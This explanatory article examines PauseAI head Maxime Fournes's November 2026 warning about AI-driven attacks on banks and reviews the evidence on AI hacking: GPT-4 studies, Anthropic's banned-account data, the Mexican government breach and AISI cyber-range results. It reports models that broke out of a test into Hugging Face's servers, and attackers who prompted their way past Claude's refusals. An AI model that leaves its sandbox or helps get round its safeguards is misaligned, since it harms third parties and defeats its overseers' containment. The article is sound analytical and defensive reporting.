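# PauseAI's November 2026 warning of AI-driven attacks on banks

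## What Maxime Fournes said about banks on 9 November 2026

PauseAI is a campaign group that wants governments to agree to halt the development of ever more powerful general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI). On 9 November 2026 its head, Maxime Fournes, warned in an interview with the news agency Anadolu that AI-driven cyberattacks could hit banks, communications networks and other essential services. He put the chance of a major AI-related cyber catastrophe within a year at about 50 per cent if nobody intervenes. The interview, bylined Esra Tekin in Istanbul, appeared in Turkish as *Yapay zekayı durdurma çağrısı yapan PauseAI Başkanı'ndan bankalar ve iletişim ağlarına* (2026). At least two other Turkish outlets reprinted the text, one in shortened form.

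Fournes is a former machine-learning engineer. In *L'IA nous échappe*, an interview for the French site Élucid, Berruyer introduced him as a co-founder of the group's French branch, Pause IA, with ten years in the AI industry. Outlets differ on his title. The Turkish texts use *başkan*, which can mean head, chair or president, while *PauseAI concerned about controversial new AI tool*, an interview by the Australian broadcaster SBS, uses "Chief Executive". "Head" is the safest English word because it fits all of these.

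### The five claims about cyberattacks

Tekin put some of Fournes's statements in quotation marks and paraphrased the rest. The quotations stand in Turkish, so any English wording of them is a translation. His claims about cyberattacks come to five:

1. The best hackers are now AIs. This is a quotation: "The best hackers are no longer humans but AIs." Fournes went on, still in quotation marks, to call this a threat that could cause catastrophe on a global scale and could send us back to the Middle Ages in a very short time.
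2. Banks, communications networks and other essential services face serious risks from AI, because AI keeps getting better at finding and exploiting weak points. This is paraphrase throughout. So are two additions: that attacks could reach past single companies to systems whole societies use, and that wider access to more advanced AI will make such attacks harder to prevent.
3. The danger has two sources, people who attack with AI and AI systems that act on their own. Tekin gives this in paraphrase and again in quotation: the threat may come from misuse or from "AIs themselves behaving badly".
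4. Without intervention, a major AI-related cyber catastrophe within a year has a chance of about 50 per cent. This is paraphrase, and the article contains no definition of "catastrophe".
5. Countries should decide jointly to halt the development of increasingly powerful AI systems that can do many different kinds of work. This too is paraphrase. Research could continue on systems built for one particular job, and Fournes insisted, in a quotation, that PauseAI is "not fundamentally against AI".

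In the rest of the interview, Fournes described a vicious circle in military use, in which each side hands more of its chain of command to AI to keep up with the other. He said that AI systems already inside the laboratories could automate about 80 per cent of white-collar work. He also called a US-China agreement to restrict superintelligent AI far more realistic than most people think, because the rest of the world would follow.

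### What the wording will bear

The article's direct quotations from Fournes do not contain the word "bank". Every statement about banks in the article is Tekin's summary of what he said. The summary may still be accurate, but its exact wording can't be relied on as his.

The detail that the attacks could come "within months" also appears only as a paraphrase, in Tekin's opening sentence. The only period given later for a cyberattack is the year attached to the 50 per cent figure. Fournes may have made two separate forecasts, one for attacks on banks and one for a catastrophe, which would be consistent with each other. Or Tekin may have condensed a looser remark for the opening sentence.

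The meaning of "attack" in that sentence also matters. If it means any attack on a bank in which AI plays a part, the forecast had come true before he made it. DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* reports that hackers used the AI models Claude and Grok against more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America and obtained customer data and account details. The claim is only interesting if it means attacks that stop banks from working, or that spread. There is less evidence of such attacks. An analysis by experts at the European Central Bank (ECB), summarised in Kurir's *Veštačka inteligencija ubrzava sajber napade*, found that euro-area banks had so far had no major trouble with cyberattacks, and that failures at outside IT suppliers caused their outages more often than hackers did. The same experts still thought that a cyber incident could spread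 to the whole financial system.

Fournes was speaking to a news agency, not to the banks, and PauseAI's stated aim is to build public pressure for government action. The Turkish headline can mean either a warning of attacks on banks or a warning to banks, because the ending on the word for "networks" can attach to "attack" or to "warning". The portal Haberler.com wrongly chose the second meaning when it headed its complete reprint *PauseAI Başkanı Fournes, bankaları aylar içinde yapay zeka saldırısına karşı uyardı* (Fournes "warned banks"). Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, had warned banks directly four months earlier. On 7 July she wrote to them about "pivotal changes to the cyber security landscape" and gave them until 31 October, a deadline that passed before Fournes's interview, to submit AI security plans, according to Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for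 AI-related collapse in cyber defences*.

The newspaper Sabah published a shortened version, *Yapay zeka uzmanından dünyayı sarsacak uyarı*, with a different emphasis. It opens with a "world-shaking" warning from an "AI expert" that a great cyber catastrophe could come within a year. The summary under the headline gives the 50 per cent figure without "about" or the condition that nobody intervenes, though the body includes both. The editors cut the passages on jobs, on a US-China agreement and on what kind of halt PauseAI wants. The demand that the forecast was meant to support appears only in a clause describing PauseAI as a campaign for a pause in the development of superintelligent AI.

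Tekin reported Fournes's remarks alongside recent incidents, including the theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and the sabotage of commercial refrigeration in Europe. None of these was an attack on a bank, and Tekin does not attribute the examples to Fournes, so they should not count as his evidence. Anadolu noted that nobody had confirmed AI's role in some of the intrusions, and that investigators had not established one in the refrigeration case. In the printed text, Fournes gives no test result or incident to support the claim that AIs are the best hackers, and does not explain the 50 per cent figure.

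Others had given time frames similar to his, however. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that a swarm of AI agents might be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not put more work into safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). On 9 October, Anadolu's *AI firms prepare for backlash over potential catastrophic event* (2026) summarised reporting by the US outlet Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies privately feared an AI-driven attack that would disrupt banking, internet access, electricity or water. Axios also reported that industry insiders thought such an attack could happen within six to twelve months. Five days later Bill Gates warned that criminals using advanced AI without safeguards could cause major cyber disruption within a year,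 according to IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates Warns Really 'Bad People' Will Exploit AI* (2026).

Fournes's forecast was close to what people inside the industry he wants to stop were already saying. Their agreement gives the forecast some support, but less than it seems to, because he and they watch the same models and read about the same break-ins. He went further by putting odds on the event.

### One flaw in one bank's software

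Whether this is plausible depends on a few technical ideas, and one invented example explains most of them. Suppose a bank lets customers upload documents when they apply for a loan. The bank opens the documents with a program it did not write, which many other firms also use. Years ago, a programmer made a small mistake in that program. Because of the mistake, a file built in a certain unusual way can make the program carry out instructions hidden in the file. The mistake is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the owner did not intend.

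Flaws of this kind can go unnoticed for decades. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes a few lines of code that a programmer added to a widely used piece of video software in 2003. Security experts and automated tools checked the code for two decades and found nothing wrong. In March 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in it. The same model found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. Banks have particular reason to worry about such flaws, because many still run on decades-old technology.

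A flaw is a zero-day as long as no one who could repair it, including the program's maker, knows about it, and no repair exists. The term refers to who knows about the flaw, so even a fairly harmless one can be a zero-day. The press often gets this slightly wrong. *Banks Brace for Wave of AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, an article on the site iAfrica, describes zero-days as flaws "so dangerous that developers must fix them immediately upon disclosure".

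If a well-meaning researcher discovers the mistake in the bank's document program, the maker hears of it and writes a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. A criminal would instead develop an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability, in this case a file that reliably triggers the mistake. Even a working exploit gives the criminal only initial access. The loan-document program does not move money, and a well-run bank puts further checks between it and the systems that do. Michael Harding, founder of Foundation.Ventures, makes the related point in Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026) that a bank has to know who authorised a payment, what they authorised and whether anyone manipulated the instruction, and that a successful login is not enough to establish all of this.

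The release of a patch starts a new race between attackers and the firms that need to install it. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program, see which lines changed, and work out what was wrong with the old ones, which are still running at every firm that has not installed the update. Suppose a bank tests the patch for two weeks first, because a faulty update could bring its services down. An attacker who needs a month to work backwards from the patch to an exploit would be too late, but one who needs a day would have thirteen days to attack the bank through a publicly known flaw.

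John Hultquist of Google thinks AI has produced the second kind of attacker. In Computertrends' Czech-language interview *John Hultquist, Google*, he says that AI can turn a released patch into an exploit before organisations can react, and that "human patching is dead". The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, also warned in June 2026 that response times had shrunk from days to minutes. Brazil's central bank said on 2 December that institutions had less time to fix flaws before criminals used them.

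Banks cannot simply speed up to match attackers. According to Kurir's summary, the ECB's experts said that defenders are held back by the high cost of the most advanced models, the slowdown these models cause in the systems that use them, and strict regulatory and governance procedures. Attackers do not need a committee's approval to make changes.

But AI also helps defenders find flaws so they can repair them. Microsoft researchers reported on 2 December that they had used AI to identify 266 previously unknown vulnerabilities, all of which now have patches, two executives told Khaleej Times. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to a group of defenders that included Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, and to more than 40 other organisations. The recipients included several US banks but, at the time, no banks in Australia, the United Kingdom or the rest of Europe.

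Which side gains more is disputed. Toby Walsh, professor of AI at UNSW Sydney, argues in *Banks Brace for Wave of AI-Powered Cyberattacks* that defence is fundamentally harder, because software is so complex that almost nobody can guarantee a program free of mistakes. Hultquist is more hopeful about the long run. He expects developers to check new code with the best models before release and so ship their strongest code yet. He is more concerned about old code, all of which somebody must repair before attackers get to it. If he is right, the danger is greatest during the changeover, and Fournes's one-year window falls in the middle of it.

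### Models, agents and two kinds of harm

In April 2026, Mythos Preview was a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release. A company can make that choice as long as the model runs only on computers the company controls, where it can also refuse requests and cut off customers. The maker of an open-weight model has no such control after release, because anyone can download and run the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. The ECB's experts singled out inexpensive Chinese models of this type, since users can download them, train them further and remove their safeguards.

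This supports Fournes's remark about wider access. A company may restrict access to the strongest hacking model of a given month, but the risk to banks depends on how soon a comparable model is free to download. Hultquist expected a Chinese model about as capable as Mythos within six months, and said he would be surprised not to see many Mythos-like models within a year. He did not say how many of them would be open-weight.

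A model that only answers questions could explain to a criminal what kinds of mistakes document programs tend to contain. An AI agent, a program in which an AI model plans a series of actions and carries them out with tools, could conduct the attack itself, probing the bank's website, noting what failed and choosing the next attempt accordingly, all night if necessary. Hultquist's team has watched a Chinese attacker do something similar with an AI hacking framework. The framework had a memory, mapped the target's system and ran one tool after another until something worked.

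Agents are also why Fournes could speak of two sources of danger, misuse and unintended autonomous action. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI to attack, such as a criminal who points an agent at the loan-document program. Unintended autonomous action is harm done by an AI agent that goes beyond what its operator meant it to do. For example, a security firm might ask an agent to test the firm's own copy of the same program, and the agent might break into the bank's copy as well in pursuit of that task. Veiga defines "going rogue" in much the same way, as action beyond the task someone gave the AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed real cases of this in July 2026.

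Some commentators think this second category draws too much attention. enikos.gr's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek account of a Washington Post article, describes two incidents. In one, people used more than 30 AI agents to overrun a company's network in 14 minutes, steal its data and lock its files for ransom. In the other, researchers at an AI company told their models to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and the models broke out of the test and into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The article argues that AI is to blame in neither case because people set the goals, and that worrying about machines with their own aims distracts from what people can already do to each other with such software.

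The objection seems fair as a point about blame. "AIs themselves behaving badly" may suggest an AI that wished someone harm, and nothing in the Hugging Face case requires one. But the distinction between misuse and AIs behaving badly still holds, because nobody involved wanted Hugging Face's servers broken into. Only better containment at the developer would have prevented the break-in, not rules about who may use a model. For banks, the evidence is stronger for misuse, since the attacks on Latin American financial institutions were misuse, whereas the agents that left OpenAI's test broke into an AI company.

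## 2023 to early 2026: PauseAI's first warnings and the first AI-assisted attacks

Fournes's warning to Anadolu repeated one that PauseAI had been making since its first weeks. Joep Meindertsma, a software engineer, launched the group in May 2023 and took a break from running a technology company to work on it. The following month, Euronews reported that his greatest concrete fear was AI that could find zero-days. The article described the danger as superintelligent systems that, once connected, could shut down power grids or weapons, but it did not mention banks.

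In the same interview, Meindertsma saw "a real chance" that someone would invent a superintelligent machine within "the next couple of months", which he said would be the end of humanity as we know it. No one did. This doesn't refute him, because he claimed only a chance, but it does count against his judgement that it could happen so soon. PauseAI has since used milder wording on its website, which describes "a small but realistic chance" that superintelligence is very close. The worry about zero-days has held up much better. Nearly three years later, in spring 2026, Mythos Preview was finding vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades.

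Meindertsma wanted one government to call a summit and get the others to agree to a moratorium. He argued that companies could not stop by themselves because they were competing with each other. An AI safety summit took place that November at Bletchley Park in England, but it did not produce a moratorium. PauseAI protested outside.

Fournes joined in the same month. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, an announcement from the end of 2025, says he grew worried after the release of GPT-3.5 in 2022 and took a sabbatical from engineering to decide what to do about it. He led the French branch and appeared regularly in French media before taking over the global organisation. By then PauseAI had grown from a single-country initiative into a network of national groups. His training should help him judge how fast models improve, but judging how well banks defend themselves takes different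 knowledge, and the announcement mentions no work in computer security.

### Three conditions for a disaster

The group's fullest account of the danger is a web page, PauseAI's *Cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models*, which in its present form cites research from 2024. Its worst case is a virus that uses many zero-days at once, infects computers whatever their operating system, and then steals data, locks files for ransom or disables the machines. Banks get one line, as places from which criminals could steal money, though payments also appear among the services that would fail if devices stopped working. According to the page, the story can only happen if three things are true:

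1. AI models become able to find zero-days.
2. Such a model gets into the hands of bad actors, because its parameters leak, because its maker publishes them or because a malicious group builds the model itself.
3. The attack comes before defenders have patched the vulnerabilities.

PauseAI gives two reasons to expect late patches. The first, that writing a patch and installing it on every machine takes far longer than attacking, is sound. The second, that an attacker needs only one vulnerability while defenders have to find them all, is a common saying in computer security but only half true. To empty a bank's accounts or stop its payments, an attacker has to complete an attack chain, the sequence of steps from first entry into a network to the final goal, and defenders can break it at any step.

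Elsewhere on the page, PauseAI warns that a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from what people want, might create and release such a virus by itself. The list also leaves out this possibility, which would not require any bad actor to obtain the model.

The page says AI models are not yet as good at hacking as the best humans, "so right now the danger is limited". In November 2026, Fournes told Anadolu that the best hackers were now AIs, so by PauseAI's own reasoning that limit no longer applied.

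### What GPT-4 could do in 2024

PauseAI cites four results about GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, as evidence that the first condition was on its way. It reports the headline figures accurately but leaves out most of the test conditions.

The claim that GPT-4 can hack websites by itself comes from Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). They set up isolated test websites with 15 vulnerabilities between them. The GPT-4 agent had a browser, a few documents about web attacks and an instruction to hack the site, but no hint about which vulnerability to look for. It had five tries of up to ten minutes at each vulnerability and succeeded at least once on 11 of the 15. Overall, 43 per cent of its tries succeeded. GPT-3.5 succeeded on one of the 15, and eight open-weight models succeeded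 on none.

The researchers then tested the agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they were old and probably neglected. It found a vulnerability on one of them, a site that held no personal information. This was the closest any of the four studies came to finding a real zero-day, and it was harmless. Within days, the security researcher Chris Rohlf objected in a post titled *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). The results on the 50 real sites suggest that agents can occasionally do so, which would have been a fairer claim than either title makes.

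PauseAI makes a better point when it notes that this study's result appeared 18 months after GPT-4 finished training. A model can have a dangerous ability long before anybody tests for it.

Two months later the same group produced the figure that PauseAI quotes as "87% of tested vulnerabilities". In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 publicly disclosed flaws in open-source software. A one-day vulnerability is one that has been disclosed but not yet patched on a given system. With the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 within five tries. Its success rate on a single try was 40 per cent. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one flaw, or 7 per cent, although it correctly identified five. PauseAI does not mention the 7 per cent figure, which is much more relevant to zero-days than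 the 87 per cent.

The Stack reported Rohlf's complaint that the group had not released its prompts, the written instructions it gave the model. The group said it withheld them for ethical reasons and would share them on request. That is a respectable reason, but most readers could not check how much the instructions had helped the model.

The third result concerns teams of agents that PauseAI said could "exploit real-world zero-day vulnerabilities". Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, divided the work among several GPT-4 agents. A planner explored the website, a manager assigned tasks, and specialists each tried one kind of attack. The team exploited 42 per cent of 14 vulnerabilities within five tries and succeeded in 18 per cent of single tries, about four times the rate of a lone agent without a description of the flaw.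 All 14 flaws were already public, but the researchers called them zero-days because they were published after GPT-4's training data ended. *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on a similar system, remarks on this unusual use of the term. It also gives the success rate as 53 per cent on 15 flaws, the figures from an earlier version of the study. The agents also had other help, including login accounts where an attack needed one.

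PauseAI's remaining claim, that GPT-4 outperforms 88 per cent of human hackers in a contest, goes back to *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (2024). GPT-4 did better than 88.5 per cent of the players in one past capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into deliberately flawed programs to find a hidden piece of text. The paper concludes that such models are not ready to replace human experts. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) compared models with human players in two years of another contest. GPT-4 won points in the 2023 qualifying round but none in that year's final or in the 2022 events.

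The Illinois group around Fang and Zhu preferred to report the best of five tries because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. That is a fair choice for a neglected website, but a bank's security staff might notice the failed tries, and none of these tests included security staff.

Taken together, the studies are more relevant to late patching than to finding zero-days. In early 2024, GPT-4 was poor at discovering flaws but surprisingly good at exploiting flaws that others had described, at an estimated $8.80 per successful exploit. It posed little threat to a bank that patched promptly. These results are now dated, because the models that attackers and defenders used in 2026 were far stronger.

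### The 93 per cent who expected a catastrophe

PauseAI also says on its page that over 93 per cent of security experts expect a "far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event" within two years, but it doesn't name a survey. The wording matches a finding that the World Economic Forum publicised in January 2023, from a survey of security and business leaders about the effects of geopolitical instability. If that is the source, the experts were not thinking mainly of AI, and the two-year period ended in January 2025.

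No cyberattack of that size came in those two years. The closest event was an accident in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The forecast could be called correct if accidents count, but as a forecast of attacks it failed, even though nearly all the people who work on the subject had agreed with it. That is a reason to be cautious about the similar time frames that AI executives were giving in autumn 2026.

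### The accounts that Anthropic banned

By 2025 there was evidence from real attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done with Claude and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The 13,873 actions they observed covered every stage of an attack.

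Most of the accounts used Claude for preparation. About two-thirds had it write malicious software, and only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement, which means going from the first computer an attacker enters to others in the same network. Over the year, use shifted slightly towards work inside a victim's network. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that use of Claude to find valid user accounts in a network rose by 8.9 per cent, while its use for phishing (sending deceptive messages) fell by 8.6 per cent.

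The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for how threatening the person behind the account seemed, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Most of this shift was from low to medium.

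The parts of the score are added rather than multiplied, so an account could score well above zero without having a victim. Guru and colleagues acknowledge this and say the score measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack would succeed. The rise from 33 to 56 per cent therefore doesn't show that more attacks succeeded.

The larger difficulty is how the accounts were selected. The 832 were only some of the accounts that Anthropic banned for such activity, chosen because the company had enough detail about them. The sample excludes people Anthropic never caught and everyone who used another company's model or an open-weight one. If Anthropic got better at spotting serious attackers during the year, the share of risky accounts would have risen even if the attackers hadn't changed, and the researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. A share within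 a selected group also can't show that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, as the researchers state, though that may well be true.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Code, its programming agent, had carried out most of an espionage campaign, needing human input only at a few key moments. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a state-sponsored group. The attackers compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They used 30 techniques from the catalogue, no more than many medium-risk accounts did, but had built software around the model that let it move from one stage of the attack to the next by itself. Anthropic's original announcement listed financial institutions among roughly 30 targets, so AI-run attacks were already targeting financial firms a year before Fournes's interview, though the known successes were against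 other kinds of targets.

### Nine Mexican government agencies

The best-documented crime of the period began the following month, in late December 2025. By mid-February 2026 an intruder had broken into nine Mexican government agencies and taken more than 150 gigabytes of data, according to *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026). The data concerned up to 195 million people. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the total presumably includes duplicates and people who have died.

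Nearly everything known about the breach comes from Gambit Security, the Israeli company that investigated it. Gambit had a commercial interest in a dramatic story. It had announced $61 million in funding the week before, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. But Anthropic looked into the claims and banned the accounts involved, which supports the main points of Gambit's story. Sources disagree on some details. Crisanto and colleagues describe a single attacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* describes a small group.

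Gambit estimates that Claude Code generated and ran about 75 per cent of the remote hacking activity, with more than 1,000 written requests leading to over 5,000 commands. The attackers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse data, which would normally have taken a team. According to Live Science, they passed data from 305 internal servers through it and gave the resulting 2,597 reports back to Claude. Some of the reports named the next system to attack and the login details to use.

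People chose to attack the Mexican state, directed the campaign and broke into several of the agencies by hand. They also had to get past Claude's safeguards, which took about 40 minutes at the outset. Claude asked for proof that they had permission and declined to build certain tools. These refusals recurred throughout the campaign and slowed the attackers but did not stop them.

Many of the weaknesses were ordinary, and Crisanto and colleagues point to four standard measures that could have dealt with them: installing patches, changing passwords and keys regularly, dividing networks so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest, and running software that detects intruders on individual machines. AI left less time for these measures to work, because the attackers could study an unfamiliar system and fit an attack to it within hours instead of days or weeks.

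A financial firm may have been among the victims. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, counted ten government bodies and a financial institution. He wrote this on 1 March, before Gambit published its full technical report in April, and later accounts list nine agencies and no financial institution. His article is weak evidence that a bank was attacked, and it gives no sign that one had to stop its services.

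### The three conditions in early 2026

PauseAI had expected zero-days to be the turning point, but attackers did a great deal of damage before they needed any. The intruders in Mexico exploited at least 20 security flaws, many of them avoidable, and most of the accounts Anthropic studied were used to seek help writing malicious software. Neither case settled whether models could find large numbers of serious new vulnerabilities, a question that remained open until Mythos Preview in the spring.

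Access turned out to be easier than PauseAI had supposed. The attackers in the Mexican case used commercial services, one of which cost around $20 a month at the entry level, and got past the model's refusals through prompting. They did not have to steal a model, download an open-weight one or train their own. PauseAI's list of ways a model might reach bad actors leaves out this route. Anthropic could still close the attackers' accounts. Open-weight models would have avoided that risk, but they had failed every test in the 2024 hacking studies. The risk from them would grow a great deal once they caught up.

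Late patching was a problem long before AI, and the Mexican agencies had it too. But defenders now had less time to respond. Crisanto and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine they entered to others in the network, 65 per cent faster than the year before. The figure covers criminals in general, so the increase in speed can't all be attributed to AI.

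The Mexican attackers copied data but left the agencies' systems running, a different kind of harm from the one PauseAI feared. In a company blog post that Live Science quotes, Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said the attack could just as easily have wiped all the data and left the systems beyond recovery. With that much access, the attackers could certainly have destroyed a lot, but whether the agencies could have recovered depends on whether they kept backups that the attackers could not reach.

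## April to December 2026: how well AI models hack in tests

Fournes cited no test when he told Anadolu that the best hackers were now AIs. He could have cited several, and a more striking one appeared within a month. The results support him on some parts of hacking, but there is little or no public measurement of some other parts that an attack on a bank would require.

### What Anthropic found with Mythos Preview

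Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, describes how the team had spent the previous month using the model to look for flaws in software. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave the model a paragraph of instructions that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its suspicions and wrote a report, with an exploit if it could make one. Each copy of the model worked on a different file, so that the team wouldn't collect the same flaw hundreds of times, and a final copy discarded reports that were correct but trivial.

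They found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and by their count thousands of vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The count of thousands is partly an extrapolation. Security contractors had checked 198 of the vulnerability reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. The team sent the reports that looked most serious for checking first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest. Anthropic kept the details of nearly all the flaws secret because software makers had so far patched fewer than 1 per cent of them. It published digital fingerprints of some reports, which let outsiders confirm later that the company had them in April.

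A comparison with Anthropic's previous model is better evidence, because the same team gave both models the same work. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Opus turned those flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. The team also ran both models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash they could cause from one to five, where five means complete control over what the program does next. Opus got past level two once, while Mythos reached level five on ten fully patched programs.

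In early 2024 GPT-4 could often exploit a flaw that someone had described to it but could rarely find one. Mythos did both, even for users without security skills. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. Carlini and colleagues say they did not train the model to hack, and attribute the ability to general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, any company that makes a model better at programming will probably also make it better at hacking, even without intending to.

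Some of the best-known finds were less dangerous than they sounded. The 2003 mistake in video software was harmless until someone reworked the code in 2010, and the team doubts that a working exploit would be easy to build even now. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely rather than steal data or move money, though repeated crashes could still stop a bank from making payments. Mythos also found a flaw in the kind of program that keeps customers separate on shared cloud computers, but failed to produce a working exploit for it.

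### Puzzles and a simulated company

Anthropic was judging its own product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, provides an outside check.

AISI uses two kinds of test. The simpler is a set of 95 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as taking a program apart to see how it works, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, the highest meant for people with at least ten years' experience. At "apprentice", one of the lower levels, the best models' success rate rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

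No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time at that level. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a few weeks afterwards, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos 68.6 per cent. It is safer to call the two models equal, because AISI's two figures for Mythos differ by more than the gap between the models, although The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had edged ahead. It matters more for Fournes's argument that a second company had caught up within weeks.

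The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network on which testers practise and measure attacks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). It completed the whole attack in three attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16.

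AISI later received a newer version of Mythos. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in three. The difference could be luck, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The newer Mythos also finished "Cooling Tower", a second range that involves industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. This is stronger evidence of progress, because no model had finished that range before.

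Both ranges leave out most of what makes an attack hard. The model starts with access to the network, which has no defenders or defensive tools, and it isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A large bank's systems are unlikely to be small and weakly defended, though some of its suppliers' systems may be.

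### Zero Energy

AISI spent the following months building harder ranges. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports results from the hardest one. These results replace the spring ones as a measure of what the best models can do.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps and gave it protections that a careful firm would have, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate computer for administrators and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. Unlike in "The Last Ones", nobody deliberately built in a route for attackers. The goal was to obtain the password data of the research systems' administrator. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports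 that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the cybersecurity simulation in all 12 of its attempts. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and an infrastructure problem cut short one more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a true success rate below about 74 per cent would very rarely succeed 12 times out of 12, so luck can be ruled out as the main explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's result.

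The fastest run took five hours, the figure given in Engadget's headline and in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The median was 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). During the runs, the models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

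Fournes can't have had the GPT-6.2 result in mind, because AISI began those tests the day after his interview appeared. The tests ran from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

The range was easier than AISI meant it to be. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal machines from their starting point, though without login details. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking requests. It had disabled a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature did not work well on the simulated machines. The software was missing the last few months of patches. The network was small, without cloud services or real users, and no security team was watching it.

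Other conditions worked against the models. AISI calls the results a floor and thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. The models can probably do more than they did here, but a real company with an alert security team would probably be harder to beat than this one.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, similarly says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also told British organisations that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some company networks by themselves, given the security his agency usually finds there. He based this judgement on experience,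 since nobody has tested Astra on a sample of real companies.

### Tests on real products

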